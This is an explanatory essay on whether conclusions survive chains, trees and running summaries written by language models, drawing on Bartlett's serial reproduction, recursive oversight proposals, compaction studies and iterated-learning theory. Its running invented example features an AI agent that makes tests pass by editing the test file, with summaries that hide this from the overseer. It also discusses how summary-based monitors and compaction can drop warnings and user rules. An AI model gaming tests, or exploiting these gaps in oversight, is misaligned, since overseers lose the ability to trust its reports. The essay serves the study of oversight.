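# Serial reproduction and chains of model-written summaries: do the conclusions that oversight depends on survive?

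## Serial reproduction, recursive oversight and key claims

When people retell a text in sequence, each working from the previous version, some of its claims disappear and others change. Psychologists have studied this since the 1910s, and since 2023 researchers have run similar experiments on language models. The findings matter for AI safety because some oversight schemes have a person or another model judge long work from model-written summaries, often summaries of other summaries. The overseer can act only on what is in the last summary, so if the one statement that would have changed the decision was dropped, the overseer may approve work they would have rejected after reading it in full.

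### Serial reproduction

Serial reproduction is an experiment in which each participant retells what the previous one produced, without seeing the original. The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett devised it in the 1910s after a conversation with the mathematician Norbert Wiener, as Wagoner (2015) recounts in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*. A participant read a story or other passage, waited 15 to 30 minutes and wrote it down from memory. Bartlett gave that version to a second participant, who did the same for a third, and so on. In repeated reproduction, another of Bartlett's methods, a single person recalls the same text repeatedly at growing intervals, so every change comes from one person. *Experiments on Remembering* (1995), Bartlett's chapter on serial reproduction, first published in 1932, explains that he wanted to see what happens when the changes of many people combine,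 because rumours and folk tales take shape that way. The sequence of people through which the text passes is called a transmission chain, which Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, likens to the broken telephone game. The experimenter keeps the version from each retelling, or step, so anyone can find the step at which a claim vanished or changed.

### Recursive oversight

Training an AI system requires some way of telling good work from bad. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, pointed to tasks where nobody can do this directly, such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. They called these tasks "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can neither perform them nor take in enough of the material to judge someone else's work. Long-run results would show how good the work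 was, but for economic policy they take years to appear. Easier measures can be gamed. For example, a system rewarded for users' reported satisfaction may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances. Researchers call the problem of getting a usable training signal for such tasks scalable oversight.

Christiano and his co-authors proposed iterated amplification, in which a human expert breaks a question into subquestions, gives each one to a copy of the model in training, and composes a final answer from the copies' answers. The developers then train the model to predict this final answer on its own. At first the model answers at random and the expert does all the work. Once the model can handle simple questions, the expert can use it on the parts of slightly harder ones. The model then learns to answer those too, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, the final model approximates what an exponentially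 large team of copies of the expert would produce.

Under this scheme the expert need not see all the material. Christiano and colleagues imagine a hundred-page design document and someone asking what the largest risks of implementing it are. They hope the expert can split the question into pieces that depend on less and less of the document, until each piece depends on only a few isolated facts. In a longer example, the expert compares two designs for a public transit system by asking which is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong. The question about usefulness is split again into likely usage, common delays, and the groups of passengers each design would serve badly. The person at the top gets an answer about usefulness and can decide without opening the usage data.

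The experiments in the 2018 paper were far simpler than that. They used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and a hand-written program in place of the expert. The model learned to solve these problems almost as quickly as it did when trained on the correct answers. This is encouraging for the training procedure, but, as the paper acknowledges, it doesn't show whether people can split up messy real tasks.

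*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), from DeepMind, proposed a similar approach the same year. In ordinary reward modelling, a user gives feedback on what an AI agent does (an agent being a system that acts over many steps towards a goal). A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the user's judgements, and the agent is trained to score well with it. This works as long as the user can judge the results. The paper proposed repeating the procedure, so that agents that have learned easier tasks help the user evaluate the next, more capable agent. It lists "summarizing large quantities of data" among the forms this help might take. In its example, an agent writes fantasy novels. Reading every novel in full would be slow and expensive, so helper agents extract the plot, summarise how the characters develop, check the spelling and assess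 the flow of the prose, and the user grades the novel using their reports.

Leike and colleagues call this recursive reward modelling. They explicitly assume that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. They warn that the helpers must together assess every aspect of the result, because the new agent may push any unassessed aspect in an arbitrary direction. They leave open whether one helper's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next agent, or whether good training can dampen them. Both concerns apply to summaries. If a plot summary omits a chapter, that chapter goes unassessed and the user has no way of noticing.

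Both proposals rely on summaries, although neither is a summarisation scheme as such. A person's reading time stays fixed while the work grows, so whatever passes from a lower level to a higher one has to be much shorter than the material beneath it, or delegation saves the overseer no reading. Whoever asked a subquestion relies on the answer in place of everything that went into it. Models are also limited by their context window, the amount of text they can process at once. OpenAI researchers have already tried summaries of summaries on whole novels, and Anthropic has used them to monitor how customers use its models, as Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. The term recursive oversight covers all of these methods. It means judging work too large to inspect directly by relying on answers or summaries that models produced for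 its parts.

### Chains, trees and running summaries

Repeated summarising can take several shapes, and a claim's chances may differ from one to another.

Each chain carries a single text, and each step receives only the output of the previous step, so any difference between the first and last versions arose in the retelling. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) applies this design to language models by sending varied texts through independent chains, with the same instruction at every step. A model in such a chain has the text available as it rewrites, whereas Bartlett's participants worked from memory.

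A tree starts from many texts and merges them level by level. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used this method, called recursive summarisation. They cut a book into passages short enough for a model to summarise, joined the summaries of neighbouring passages, typically 10 to 13 at a time, and had the model summarise the result, repeating the process until one summary was left. They assigned height 0 to the summaries of the original passages, height 1 to the summaries of those summaries, and so on. To reach the final summary, a claim from the book must survive one more round of summarising than the height of the tree. If every merge joins ten summaries, a tree of height 3 covers a thousand passages, and each claim goes through only four rounds. But at every merge, unlike in a chain, the claim also competes for space with the contents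 of nine other summaries.

To produce a running summary, a model reads the passages in order and revises a single summary after each one, compressing it whenever it exceeds a set limit. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tried this method on books because they suspected a weakness in summary trees, where a model that summarises a late chapter by itself may lack the context of earlier events. Wu and his co-authors had dealt with that by also giving the model the preceding summaries. In a running summary, earlier claims have to survive more updates, so with a thousand passages, a claim from the first has to survive 999.

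Chang and colleagues call the tree method hierarchical merging and the running summary incremental updating. Both remain in use, including in *BookAsSumQA* (2025), a framework for evaluating book summaries. An AI agent also keeps a kind of running summary when it uses compaction, replacing its earlier history with a summary so it can keep working.

Serial reproduction experiments use chains, while oversight schemes mostly build trees or running summaries. A loss measured over five steps of a chain is therefore a reason for concern about a tree with five levels, but not an estimate of how much that tree will lose.

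### Key claims

Every summary leaves things out, and most omissions do no harm. The omissions that matter for oversight concern key claims, which are statements whose loss or alteration would change the overseer's decision. Whether a statement is a key claim therefore depends on the decision. For example, the name of a software library that an agent installed may be a key claim for someone checking software licences, but it is a detail for someone checking whether the program works.

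In an invented example, an AI agent spends a day repairing a faulty program and leaves a work log of 600 entries. Models summarise the log section by section, then merge the summaries until one page remains. The overseer must accept or reject the repair after reading only that page. The log contains this finding: "the tests probably passed only because the agent edited the test file (log entry 412)". Tests are small programs that check whether the main program works correctly, so an agent that rewrites them can make broken code appear to work. An overseer who saw the finding would at least delay accepting the repair and read the entry.

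The sentence has four parts, and a summary can keep some while losing others. The assertion is that the tests passed only because of the edit. The word "probably" is a hedge, wording that marks a claim as uncertain. The evidence is the edit, which anyone can inspect. It supports the assertion but doesn't prove it, because the repaired program might have passed the original tests too. The source is log entry 412, where a reader can check.

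The simplest way for a summary to lose the claim is to omit it. The top page reads "The agent repaired the fault, and all tests pass." Both statements are true, so a checker who compared the page with the log line by line would find no error, and the overseer accepts the work.

A summary can also keep a claim but change how certain it sounds. Suppose a model drops the hedge and writes "The tests passed only because the agent edited the test file." The overseer then rejects a repair that may have been sound, because a suspicion was reported as fact. Weakening the claim does damage too, because an overseer who reads "an edit to the test file may have had some influence on the results" could easily approve the repair without looking further. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of change as a problem separate from factual error. The change is the certainty of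 the rewritten text minus that of the original, each scored from 0 to 1 by how certain the text sounds, and a positive value means the rewriting has inflated the claim. Writers signal certainty with hedges such as "may", with weak verbs such as "suggest", and by naming a source ("according to"), so a rewriter can shift it by changing any of these. In one of the paper's examples, a radiology report says that extra space behind the patient's breastbone might be due to chronic lung disease, among other possible diagnoses. A language model asked to paraphrase the report attributed the space to the lung disease outright. Belem and colleagues note that a clinician who relied on the paraphrase could be pushed too early towards treating the lung disease.

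The third kind of loss separates a claim from its evidence. If the page contains the sentence "The tests probably passed only because of an edit to the test file" but no entry number, the claim and its hedge have both survived, but the overseer must search 600 entries or take the sentence on trust. Under time pressure, many would simply ask the agent whose conduct is in question. A link to the original text makes the claim easier to check. Wu and colleagues list this as an advantage of a tree of summaries, since a person who has the intermediate summaries can trace an isolated fact to the passage it came from. In the monitoring system that Sumers and colleagues built, the model cites representative interactions so that reviewers can check its conclusions against them. Such links help only with claims that reach the final summary in some form.

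The survival rate is the share of the original's claims, or of one kind of claim, still present after a given number of steps. If a text makes 40 claims and 30 remain after five steps, the survival rate at step five is 75 per cent. The rate depends on what counts as present. A scorer who looks only for the assertion will count the test-file finding as surviving even if its hedge and entry number are gone. The rate also depends on which claims are counted. A low survival rate for all claims is expected, because the overseer asked for one page and 600 log entries cannot fit on it in full. The survival rate for key claims is the one that matters for oversight. A single log with one key claim can only give a rate of 0 or 100 per cent, so researchers need many logs, each with a key claim at a known place. They can then count how many top summaries still contain that claim with its hedge and source.

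## Three answers and where they disagree

Researchers have given three answers to whether an overseer can rely on summaries of summaries. Wu and colleagues at OpenAI and Sumers and colleagues at Anthropic think an overseer can, provided each step is small enough for someone to check. Bijean Ghafouri and Emilio Ferrara, who ran the model chains in *Lost Before Translation*, argue that repeated retelling keeps a text's topic but removes what a reader needs to judge it. Researchers who study compaction think that whether a conclusion survives depends on what the summary is for, because a model that summarises so it can continue a task leaves out whatever it doesn't need for that task.

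Ghafouri and Ferrara studied messages relayed to readers, while the compaction researchers studied agents' own memory. Neither group tested an amplification scheme, so applying their arguments to oversight requires extrapolation.

### Small steps that someone can check

Wu and colleagues reject easy measurements of a summary, such as how often its words relate to the topic, because a system can be trained to score well on them without doing what people want. Splitting the job into small summaries lets people keep using their own judgement.

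Each judgement then takes little work. A person has to read a whole novel to judge a summary of it, but can judge one step by comparing a short summary with its input. At the higher levels the input consists of summaries, so it stays short however long the book is. At every step the model receives a text and shortens it, so one model can learn the whole job, and what people teach it on one part of the tree can carry over to the rest. The tree needs few levels even for a very long book. A person who doubts a statement can trace it to its source or use the lower-level summaries to write a new one.

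Sumers and colleagues add that summarising can reveal patterns that no single record contains. One request to click a button on a website looks harmless and may be ordinary software testing, but many such requests from one account may be a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Conventional monitoring uses a classifier, a model that scores each interaction separately, so it misses the pattern. A model that reads hundreds of short summaries from the same user can detect it, and can also flag kinds of misuse that nobody listed in advance. Human reviewers check the original interactions before anyone acts on the model's report.

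Leike and colleagues make the most ambitious version of the argument. They compare their scheme to a company in which each manager evaluates only the people directly below, with help from other teams, up to the chief executive. If everyone is competent, the company can do work that no single person could evaluate. They also compare it to a proof by induction. If training on the user's feedback produces trustworthy agents, and errors stay bounded as they pass from one level to the next, then trust in the lowest level extends to every level above it. Both conditions are demanding, and the paper leaves open whether they hold.

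These groups make more modest claims for their own systems. Wu and colleagues say their approach can be practical for difficult tasks involving long documents, and that the general techniques could apply to any task. They don't say that the summaries keep everything important, and they describe a case that could defeat the method, in which a novelist conveys growing resentment through small details in many chapters, each too minor to appear in its chapter's summary. Sumers and colleagues call their system early research and run it alongside ordinary classifiers. The idea that an overseer could approve an AI agent's work after reading only the top page of a tree goes beyond what either paper claims.

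### Retelling as a filter

Ghafouri and Ferrara argue that a chain of models changes the text it passes along. They think the important changes come from repetition, and that nobody can predict them by studying a single step. Hedges, for example, take effort to process and are hard to compress, so if each step has even a small chance of altering one, a long chain may shift how certain the whole text sounds. This challenges the idea of judging steps one at a time, because a reviewer could accept every step and still end up with a misleading result.

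On this account, the details that hold a story together survive, such as the place and the organisation involved. Hedges, quotations and attributions disappear, though readers need them to check or weigh what remains. When arguments compete, the stronger ones replace weaker ones that are still valid. Disagreements also change form. For example, a passage reporting that some people want wider access to data while others fear misuse becomes a list of factors to balance, which no longer shows who disagrees with whom.

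If this argument is right, the top page for the invented work log would name the program and the repair but omit the word "probably" and the entry number. The suspicion about the test file might disappear altogether, since it is one entry among hundreds that record progress. Readers might still find the page credible. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiments, people rated relayed texts on a scientific question as more credible than the originals.

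Ghafouri and Ferrara cite Bartlett, and Gordon Allport and Leo Postman's 1940s studies of rumour, for the finding that retelling makes content simpler and more uniform. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, points to mathematical models of iterated learning, in which each learner sees only what the previous one produced. These models predict that a chain will drift towards what its learners already expected and away from the evidence. If a language model assigns a high prior probability to repairs ending with passing tests, its summaries would drift towards reporting that the tests passed.

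Belem and colleagues find that most models raise certainty more often than they lower it. Ghafouri and Ferrara instead describe an attractor at moderate confidence, so that hedged texts become firmer and emphatic ones milder. On both accounts, a suspicion like the one about the test file is likely to be stated more firmly. The accounts differ on emphatic warnings such as "the agent certainly deleted the backups", which Ghafouri and Ferrara's attractor would soften. For an overseer, a softened warning could be a worse error than an overstated suspicion.

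Ghafouri and Ferrara are concerned with what happens to the public's informed judgement when models relay news and political argument. They used one model family and expect the general pattern to hold for others trained towards similar objectives. They told each model to share the important parts of a text, without mentioning any decision that depended on it. The claim that an overseer would lose the same things from a summary written for a specific decision therefore goes beyond what they tested.

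### What the summary is for

A model compacts its own history so that it can keep working. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, suggest that it therefore selects what it needs for its next steps, which is the goal and the state of the work. It can continue without a standing rule, an instruction that limits how a task may be done throughout. As they put it, "Task constraints are not necessarily needed to continue, only to continue correctly." The agent can also recover much of the lost information about the work by rereading its files, whereas the user's rule may exist only in the conversation that the summary has replaced.

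Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, explain why nobody may notice when compaction drops a rule. Removing a side constraint, such as a standing rule or a lasting preference, leaves the main goal intact but changes which behaviour is acceptable. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to email Sarah about running late and, from then on, to show the user a draft before sending anything. Without the second instruction, the assistant still has a complete and sensible task, so it carries on, and its steady progress hides the missing rule. *Governance Decay* (2026) adds that earlier work on compaction aimed at accuracy or throughput and did not measure whether such rules survived.

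This explanation differs from Ghafouri and Ferrara's. "Delete nothing until I confirm" disappears because the work can proceed without it. It contains no hedge or attribution, and it is not a weak argument competing with stronger ones. Both mechanisms could still operate in the same system. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that models strip hedges when they consolidate information into an agent's lasting memory, so a rumour that Alice is an administrator can become a plain statement that she is.

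If a summary's purpose determines what survives, the obvious remedy is to ask for a summary written for the overseer. Sumers and colleagues already do something close to this. Building on earlier research into decision-focused summarisation, they ask the model to record what the user intended and what happened in the real world. But asking may not be enough, because Salle and colleagues' prompt explicitly told models to keep constraints that should persist, and the models still dropped many of them. Wang and colleagues therefore propose handling the rules separately from the summary. A small model collects them from the user's messages, and the system appends them to each compacted history.

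Both papers make claims about what agents remember of their instructions. Saying that an overseer's summary will lose key claims for the same reason goes beyond the papers, and a summary written for a different purpose might well keep those claims. The papers apply more directly to an overseer who reads an agent's compacted history instead of the full log, since that overseer won't see whatever the agent left out.

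### The cruxes

These positions differ on whether loss keeps compounding or levels off, whether results on people apply to models, whether the lost material is what an overseer needs, and whether anyone can detect and repair the loss.

Every extra level makes a summary tree less reliable if losses keep compounding, but if they level off, a claim that survives the early rounds is fairly safe in the later ones. Wu and colleagues say that errors at lower levels compound on the way up. Salle and colleagues say that the loss of standing rules also compounds, because each new summary starts from one that already lacks them. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that the loss of facts levels off, while Belem and colleagues found that certainty kept shifting at each step in medical text but shifted mostly at the first step in scientific text. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), which concerns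 reasoning and not oversight, points out that splitting a task can also contain mistakes. The model discards its intermediate reasoning when a subtask ends, so errors in that reasoning do not spread directly to neighbouring subtasks, although a wrong answer can still pass upwards. A summary tree needs only a few rounds, but this offers little protection if most of the damage happens in the first few and losses level off only afterwards.

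Both sides appeal to human precedent. Leike and colleagues point to companies, which run on reports about reports, and Ghafouri and Ferrara point to experiments on retelling. But models, unlike Bartlett's participants, do not work from memory, and Ghafouri and Ferrara note that human retellings typically degrade information in one direction, whereas their model chains moved both high and low certainty towards the middle. Liu found another apparent difference after adapting an experiment in which people passed on messages about unfamiliar games. The human chains learned about as fast as individuals, but the model chains fell behind a single model that kept its whole history. If the human results do not transfer, they can still help researchers decide what to look for in models, but not predict how much models will lose.

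Because key claims vary with the decision, the same loss may matter to one overseer and not to another. A reviewer choosing which accounts to investigate may need only the general pattern of use, which nobody in this debate expects to vanish quickly. Someone deciding whether to accept a repair needs the suspicion about the test file, along with its hedge and source. A summariser may also be unable to tell what will matter. An edit to a test file can look routine at entry 412 and become suspicious only when a much later entry shows that the original fault is still there. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem with mystery novels, where the importance of an early detail becomes clear only at the end. Liu centres the argument on this problem, reasoning that a note can hold only what its writer has already understood.

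Checking each summary against its input can catch an omission only at the step where the claim disappears, because every later summary can be faithful to its input without the claim. Wu and colleagues' reviewers compared summaries with their direct input, not with the book. Sumers and colleagues had reviewers return to the original interactions, but only after a summary had suggested misuse. If the summary had omitted the misuse, the review would have depended on another safeguard, such as an ordinary classifier. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent plan an evaluation and another look for what the plan leaves out. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose monitors that pick out an agent's consequential decisions and link them to evidence in the record, which would let a user check them without reading everything.

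Repair seems to require the original record. When Ghafouri and Ferrara asked a model to rewrite the final message of a chain for a human reader, the rewrite did not restore the lost facts. Liu recovered most of the loss by having the model write each note from the full record instead of from the previous note. This is good evidence that repair works when the record still exists and fits within a model's context window. But people usually summarise recursively because the record is too long to fit, and in that case no single model can write the summary from the whole record.

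## How losses accumulate in a chain and in a tree

Information theory shows that a chain cannot recover what it has lost, but it does not determine how much the chain must lose. The amount lost, and whether loss keeps compounding or levels off, depend on each claim's chance of surviving a step and on whether that chance changes along the chain.

### The data processing inequality

Call the original text S and the text after n steps Sn. The mutual information between them, written I(S; Sn), is the amount by which reading Sn reduces a reader's uncertainty about S, on average. If each step receives only the previous text, this amount can never rise from one step to the next:

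I(S; S1) ≥ I(S; S2) ≥ … ≥ I(S; Sn)

This is the data processing inequality. The model that writes S3 sees only S2, so anything it adds about the original is a guess. Suppose S2 omits the edit to the test file in the invented work log. The third model might still write that the agent may have edited the tests, because agents sometimes do. But it would be just as likely to write this about any other repair with the same S2, so the sentence gives the overseer no new information about this repair.

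Acharjee, Aich and colleagues (2025), in *Who Remembers What?*, apply the inequality to chains of summaries and stress that information about the source cannot increase along the chain but need not decrease. A step that copies its input loses nothing. Proving that every step loses something takes further assumptions, such as that each step adds noise. The inequality also covers only the total amount of information, so I(S; Sn) would hardly change if a step dropped the one key claim and kept everything else.

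The inequality no longer applies to the chain of summaries once a step can consult the original. A model that writes S3 with access to the log can restore what S2 left out, which is how Liu recovered most of the loss. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), whose method *MaxIM* trains models to keep running summaries, also note that a detail missing from the latest summary is lost for good unless the model comes across it again.

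Jeong and colleagues also calculate how much a short summary can hold. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A summary of K tokens from a vocabulary of V can carry at most about K × log2(V) bits. If the record contains more information than that about the overseer's question, some of it must be lost. For 500 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, the limit is about 8,300 bits, while the answer to "did the agent edit the test file?" takes one bit. Ordinary English carries far less than the limit, but a page still has room for a few key claims. A short summary therefore has to omit most of the log, but it can still include any particular finding.

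Jeong and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the accumulated loss. If each update loses at most an amount e of the information the task depends on, then t updates lose at most t × e. But if the summary has room for everything the task depends on, a good enough summariser could lose nothing, however many updates it makes.

### Two survival curves

In the simplest model of compounding loss, a claim has the same probability r of surviving each step, so its chance of surviving n steps is r^n. At r = 0.95, that is 0.86 after three steps and 0.36 after 20. Salle and colleagues' account of compounding rule loss fits this formula.

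The alternative is to assume a stable core, a share c of the claims that always survives, while the rest halves every h steps. The survival rate after n steps is then c + (1 − c) × 2^(−n/h), which falls quickly at first and then levels off at c. The table compares the two formulas, using c = 0.34, the share of facts left after 100 steps in *Lost Before Translation*, and an invented half-life of h = 4 steps.

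| Steps | Constant rate, r = 0.95 | Stable core, c = 0.34, h = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 89% |
| 3 | 86% | 73% |
| 10 | 60% | 46% |
| 20 | 36% | 36% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 34% |

A researcher who measured survival only at step 20 could not tell these curves apart, but which one is better for oversight depends on the number of rounds. A summary tree with three or four rounds preserves more if the loss rate is constant, while a running summary with a hundred updates preserves far more if there is a stable core.

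Levelling off helps only the claims in the core. With a half-life of four steps, a claim outside the core has a 59 per cent chance of surviving three steps and a 3 per cent chance of surviving 20, and its risk of being lost at each step stays the same. The overall curve flattens because most of the fragile claims have disappeared and the durable ones remain. The average over all claims could therefore be stable while every hedge in the text disappears.

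### Conclusions that rest on several claims

A decision often depends on several claims together. In the work log, rejecting the repair might depend on five: the tests failed at first, the agent then edited the test file, the edit removed the check for the fault, the tests passed afterwards, and the fault came back in a later run. If one of these were missing, the overseer could more easily find an innocent explanation for the rest.

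If an argument depends on five claims, and each claim survives a step with probability 0.95, independently of the others, then all five survive one step with probability 0.95^5, or 77 per cent. They all survive three steps with probability 0.95^15, or 46 per cent. Three steps would therefore break the argument more often than not, even though they would keep 86 per cent of individual claims.

Losses are unlikely to be independent, though. Claims in the same sentence tend to be kept or lost together. If this were always true of all five claims, the whole argument would survive three steps 86 per cent of the time, as often as any single claim. Competition for space has the opposite effect, because keeping one claim can mean cutting another. If no chain ever lost more than one of the five claims, each loss would break the argument in a different chain, and the whole argument would survive only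 29 per cent of the time.

By contrast, correlation makes repetition less effective at preserving a warning. Suppose five passages each report the edit and the overseer needs to see only one of the reports. At least one report survives three steps more than 99.9 per cent of the time if the losses are independent, but only 86 per cent of the time if the reports are always kept or lost together. When the same model writes every summary from the same prompt, a remark it treats as routine in one passage will probably be treated the same way in the other four, so repetition may protect a warning much less than it would if losses were independent.

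Errors were also not independent in a simpler setting. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, gave models repetitive tasks with one right answer, such as replacing each letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet, and recorded how often the entire answer was correct. If errors were independent, each added letter would reduce that share by the same factor. On all 19 curves they fitted, the share stayed high for short strings and then fell faster than independent errors would allow. The drop occurred around a length that ranged from 7 to 344 items across the curves. Hou and colleagues studied errors within a single answer, not losses between summaries, and they leave the cause open. But the error rate per item may grow with the length of the task, so r measured on short texts may not apply to long ones.

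### Competition in a tree

If every merge in a tree joins 12 summaries, the final summary after three rounds of merging covers 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 passages. A claim has to survive four steps to reach it, the first summary of its passage and then three merges. At r = 0.95, it would do so 81 per cent of the time.

But 0.95 is an optimistic survival rate for a merge. A final summary of 1,000 words has an average of 0.58 words per passage. If the summaries below it are just as long, each merge reduces 12,000 words to 1,000. Whether a claim survives then depends mostly on how the model ranks it against the other claims in that merge.

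Findings that appear in many passages are more likely to reach the top of the tree. Suppose each report of a finding has a 10 per cent chance of getting there, independently of the others. If 100 passages report that the tests passed, at least one of those reports is almost certain to reach the top. The model can also combine many of them into a single sentence. A finding from just one passage has only a 10 per cent chance, and the model must select it at every merge. Trees are therefore better suited to the patterns that Sumers and colleagues look for across many interactions than to a single bad event.

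In principle, good ranking would keep the most important claims from being lost in a tree. Suppose every summary holds 20 claims and every merge keeps the 20 most important of the 240 it receives. If every model ranks claims correctly on the same scale, the 20 most important claims in the whole record will reach the top however large the tree is, because fewer than 20 claims outrank any of them. Any of these claims would be lost only if some model ranked it too low. One likely reason is that the claim's importance is not yet apparent at that point in the tree.

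Suppose models summarise the 600 entries of the work log in 12 sections of 50, then merge the 12 summaries into one page of 500 words, which is less than one word per entry. The edit to the test file, entry 412, falls in the ninth section. An entry showing that the original fault is still there, say entry 570, falls in the twelfth. Neither looks alarming alone. The two can appear together only in the final merge, and by then the ninth summary may contain only "updated the program and its tests". If each entry has an even chance of getting into its section's summary, and the chances are independent, both reach the merge one time in four. If the log contains an explicit statement of the suspicion, no model has to connect the two entries. But the models must still choose that statement over dozens of progress reports in its own section, and then over the contents of 11 other summaries.

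The same problem arises in a running summary, where a model must decide what to keep before it has read what follows. Jeong and colleagues had a model read scientific papers in pieces of about 500 tokens while keeping a summary of at most 500 tokens. They asked about technical details that appeared only in the third to seventh pieces, so the details had to survive 13 to 22 further updates. On a scale from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect answers, the model scored 17 when only prompted to update the summary. Training that rewarded correct final answers raised the score to 32. Also rewarding each update for keeping information that would help with the answers and for staying close to the text raised it to 49.

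The rate of loss depends heavily on what the summariser has learned to keep. However, the trained models had practised on other papers with questions about the same early pieces, but an overseer usually can't tell a summariser in advance which part of a log will contain the key claim.

### Drift towards prior expectations

The survival formulas describe what disappears. The theory of iterated learning predicts what replaces it.

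Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, modelled how a language changes when each generation learns it from the one before. Each learner receives data d, such as a set of sentences, and considers hypotheses h about the language that produced it. The learner gives each hypothesis a prior probability p(h) before seeing the data, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate its posterior probability p(h|d), which is proportional to p(d|h) × p(h). Here p(d|h) is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The learner draws a hypothesis at random according to the posterior probabilities and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

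Griffiths and Kalish proved that, under certain assumptions, the chain converges to the prior. As the chain grows, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw. The original data lose their influence because they enter the chain only once, while the prior acts at every step. If the hypotheses in one generation already follow the prior, the data they produce occur exactly as often as the next learner would expect, and updating on such data gives back the prior on average. The chain therefore stays at the prior once it gets there, and under the assumptions no other distribution is stable.

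In an example with invented numbers, each model in a chain starts with a 90 per cent prior that a repair is sound. It reads the previous model's one-word verdict, "sound" or "faulty", samples a conclusion from the posterior, and passes on a verdict that matches this conclusion 95 per cent of the time. If the first model reads "faulty", it has a 32 per cent chance of concluding that the repair is sound. That chance rises to 69 per cent for the third model and 89 per cent for the tenth. A chain that began with "sound" would also settle at about 90 per cent. By the tenth step the verdict carries almost no information about the repair, even though every model follows Bayes' rule.

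If learners always choose the most probable hypothesis instead of drawing one at random, the outcome changes and depends on how noisy the messages are and how much they contain. A weak preference can then become a strong one. Suppose half the messages in the example have no bearing on whether the repair is sound, so the reader falls back on the prior. A summary that omits the edit to the test file could be such a message. The formula from Griffiths and Kalish then gives a 95 per cent chance that a model far along the chain concludes "sound", whether the prior was 90 per cent or only 51.

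Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, extended the result to Bartlett's method, with memory in place of learning. In their experiments, people saw a fish and reproduced its width from memory. The model predicts that the average reproduction falls between the width they saw, x, and the average width they expected, m. It equals w × x + (1 − w) × m, where w is 1/(1 + a/b), a is the variance of the noise in perception, and b is the variance of the widths people expect. After n steps, only w^n of the original's distance from m remains on average, which has the same form as the constant-rate survival formula. The drift toward m is faster when perception is noisier and slower when the widths people expect vary more.

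The experiments broadly agreed with the model. In one, Xu and Griffiths analysed data from 28 students who had no training on typical widths and who received their own reproductions back as new fish. Chains that started at 5.75 cm and chains that started at 2.63 cm both ended near 3.5 cm on average. In another, people first learned that red fish and blue fish had different typical widths. When they could see the colours, the chains of 34 out of 35 participants settled into two groups instead of one, so the chains were not simply moving towards an overall average. However, Xu and Griffiths tested only one dimension, and a story or a work log has many.

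Model summarisers violate several of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires that all learners share one prior and one way of producing data, that each sees only the previous learner's output, and that each knows how learners produce that output. The chain must also be able to get from any state to any other, without being locked into a regular cycle. Griffiths and Kalish use the term "sink" for a state that a chain can enter but never leave. If there are several sinks, where the chain ends up can depend on where it began.

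The learners in the theorem produce fresh data from a hypothesis, but a model given a text can repeat it word for word, so a chain of models can settle on wording that it never leaves. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026), models rephrased single sentences 50 times in a row. When a model always chose the most probable next token, the chain typically settled into one sentence or a short cycle within a few steps. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue", which keeps the original meaning indefinitely. When the models chose at random among likely tokens, the chains kept producing new sentences for longer. Some facts also survived 100 steps in *Lost Before Translation*, which shows that a long chain of models can retain part of its starting text.

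Real systems may also switch prompts or models between steps. Geng and colleagues point out that the probabilities of moving from one text to another then vary along the chain. Different models may have different priors, in which case there is no single prior for the chain to approach.

Unlike the theorem's chain, a tree also combines evidence from 12 separate branches at each merge. But in the work log, the other 11 summaries cover other entries. Unless a model reopens the log or another entry mentions the edit, evidence about entry 412 enters the tree only once, at the bottom. The models' expectations about how repairs usually end can then influence how that evidence is summarized at every round. We can't use the theorem to predict how far a summary will drift towards those expectations in so few rounds.

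## What chains of people keep and lose

Experiments have measured how much of a text people lose when they retell it, and some tracked the main point separately from the details. The main event of a short story usually lasted longer than the details, but when people shortened medical abstracts step by step, the conclusion deteriorated more than any other part.

### Folk tales and rumours

Bartlett's best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale of about 330 words. Two young men meet a war party in canoes. One refuses to join because he might be killed and his relatives do not know where he has gone. The other goes to the fight, hears that he has been shot, feels no pain and concludes that his companions are ghosts. He returns home, tells his story and dies at sunrise. By the tenth version in one of Bartlett's chains, the fight and the death remained, but the ghosts and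 the supernatural explanation that connected the two events had gone. The man who stays behind now has an old mother to support, and the other dies of a wound from an ordinary fight.

Bartlett chose the tale because it came from a culture very unlike that of his British participants, so he expected large changes. But he also found almost every possible error with familiar material, when participants who mostly followed cricket reproduced a newspaper report of a match. Arguments shrank to bare statements of conventional opinion. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few steps, and some opinions and conclusions turned into their opposites.

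Bartlett published examples with commentary but did not calculate survival rates, so we can't tell from his work how often a conclusion was likely to reverse. Later psychologists criticised his methods as loose. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, noted that nobody had successfully replicated his experiments on repeated reproduction. They followed his procedure closely, testing the same people on "The War of the Ghosts" after 15 minutes, a week and six months. They confirmed that errors grow over time.

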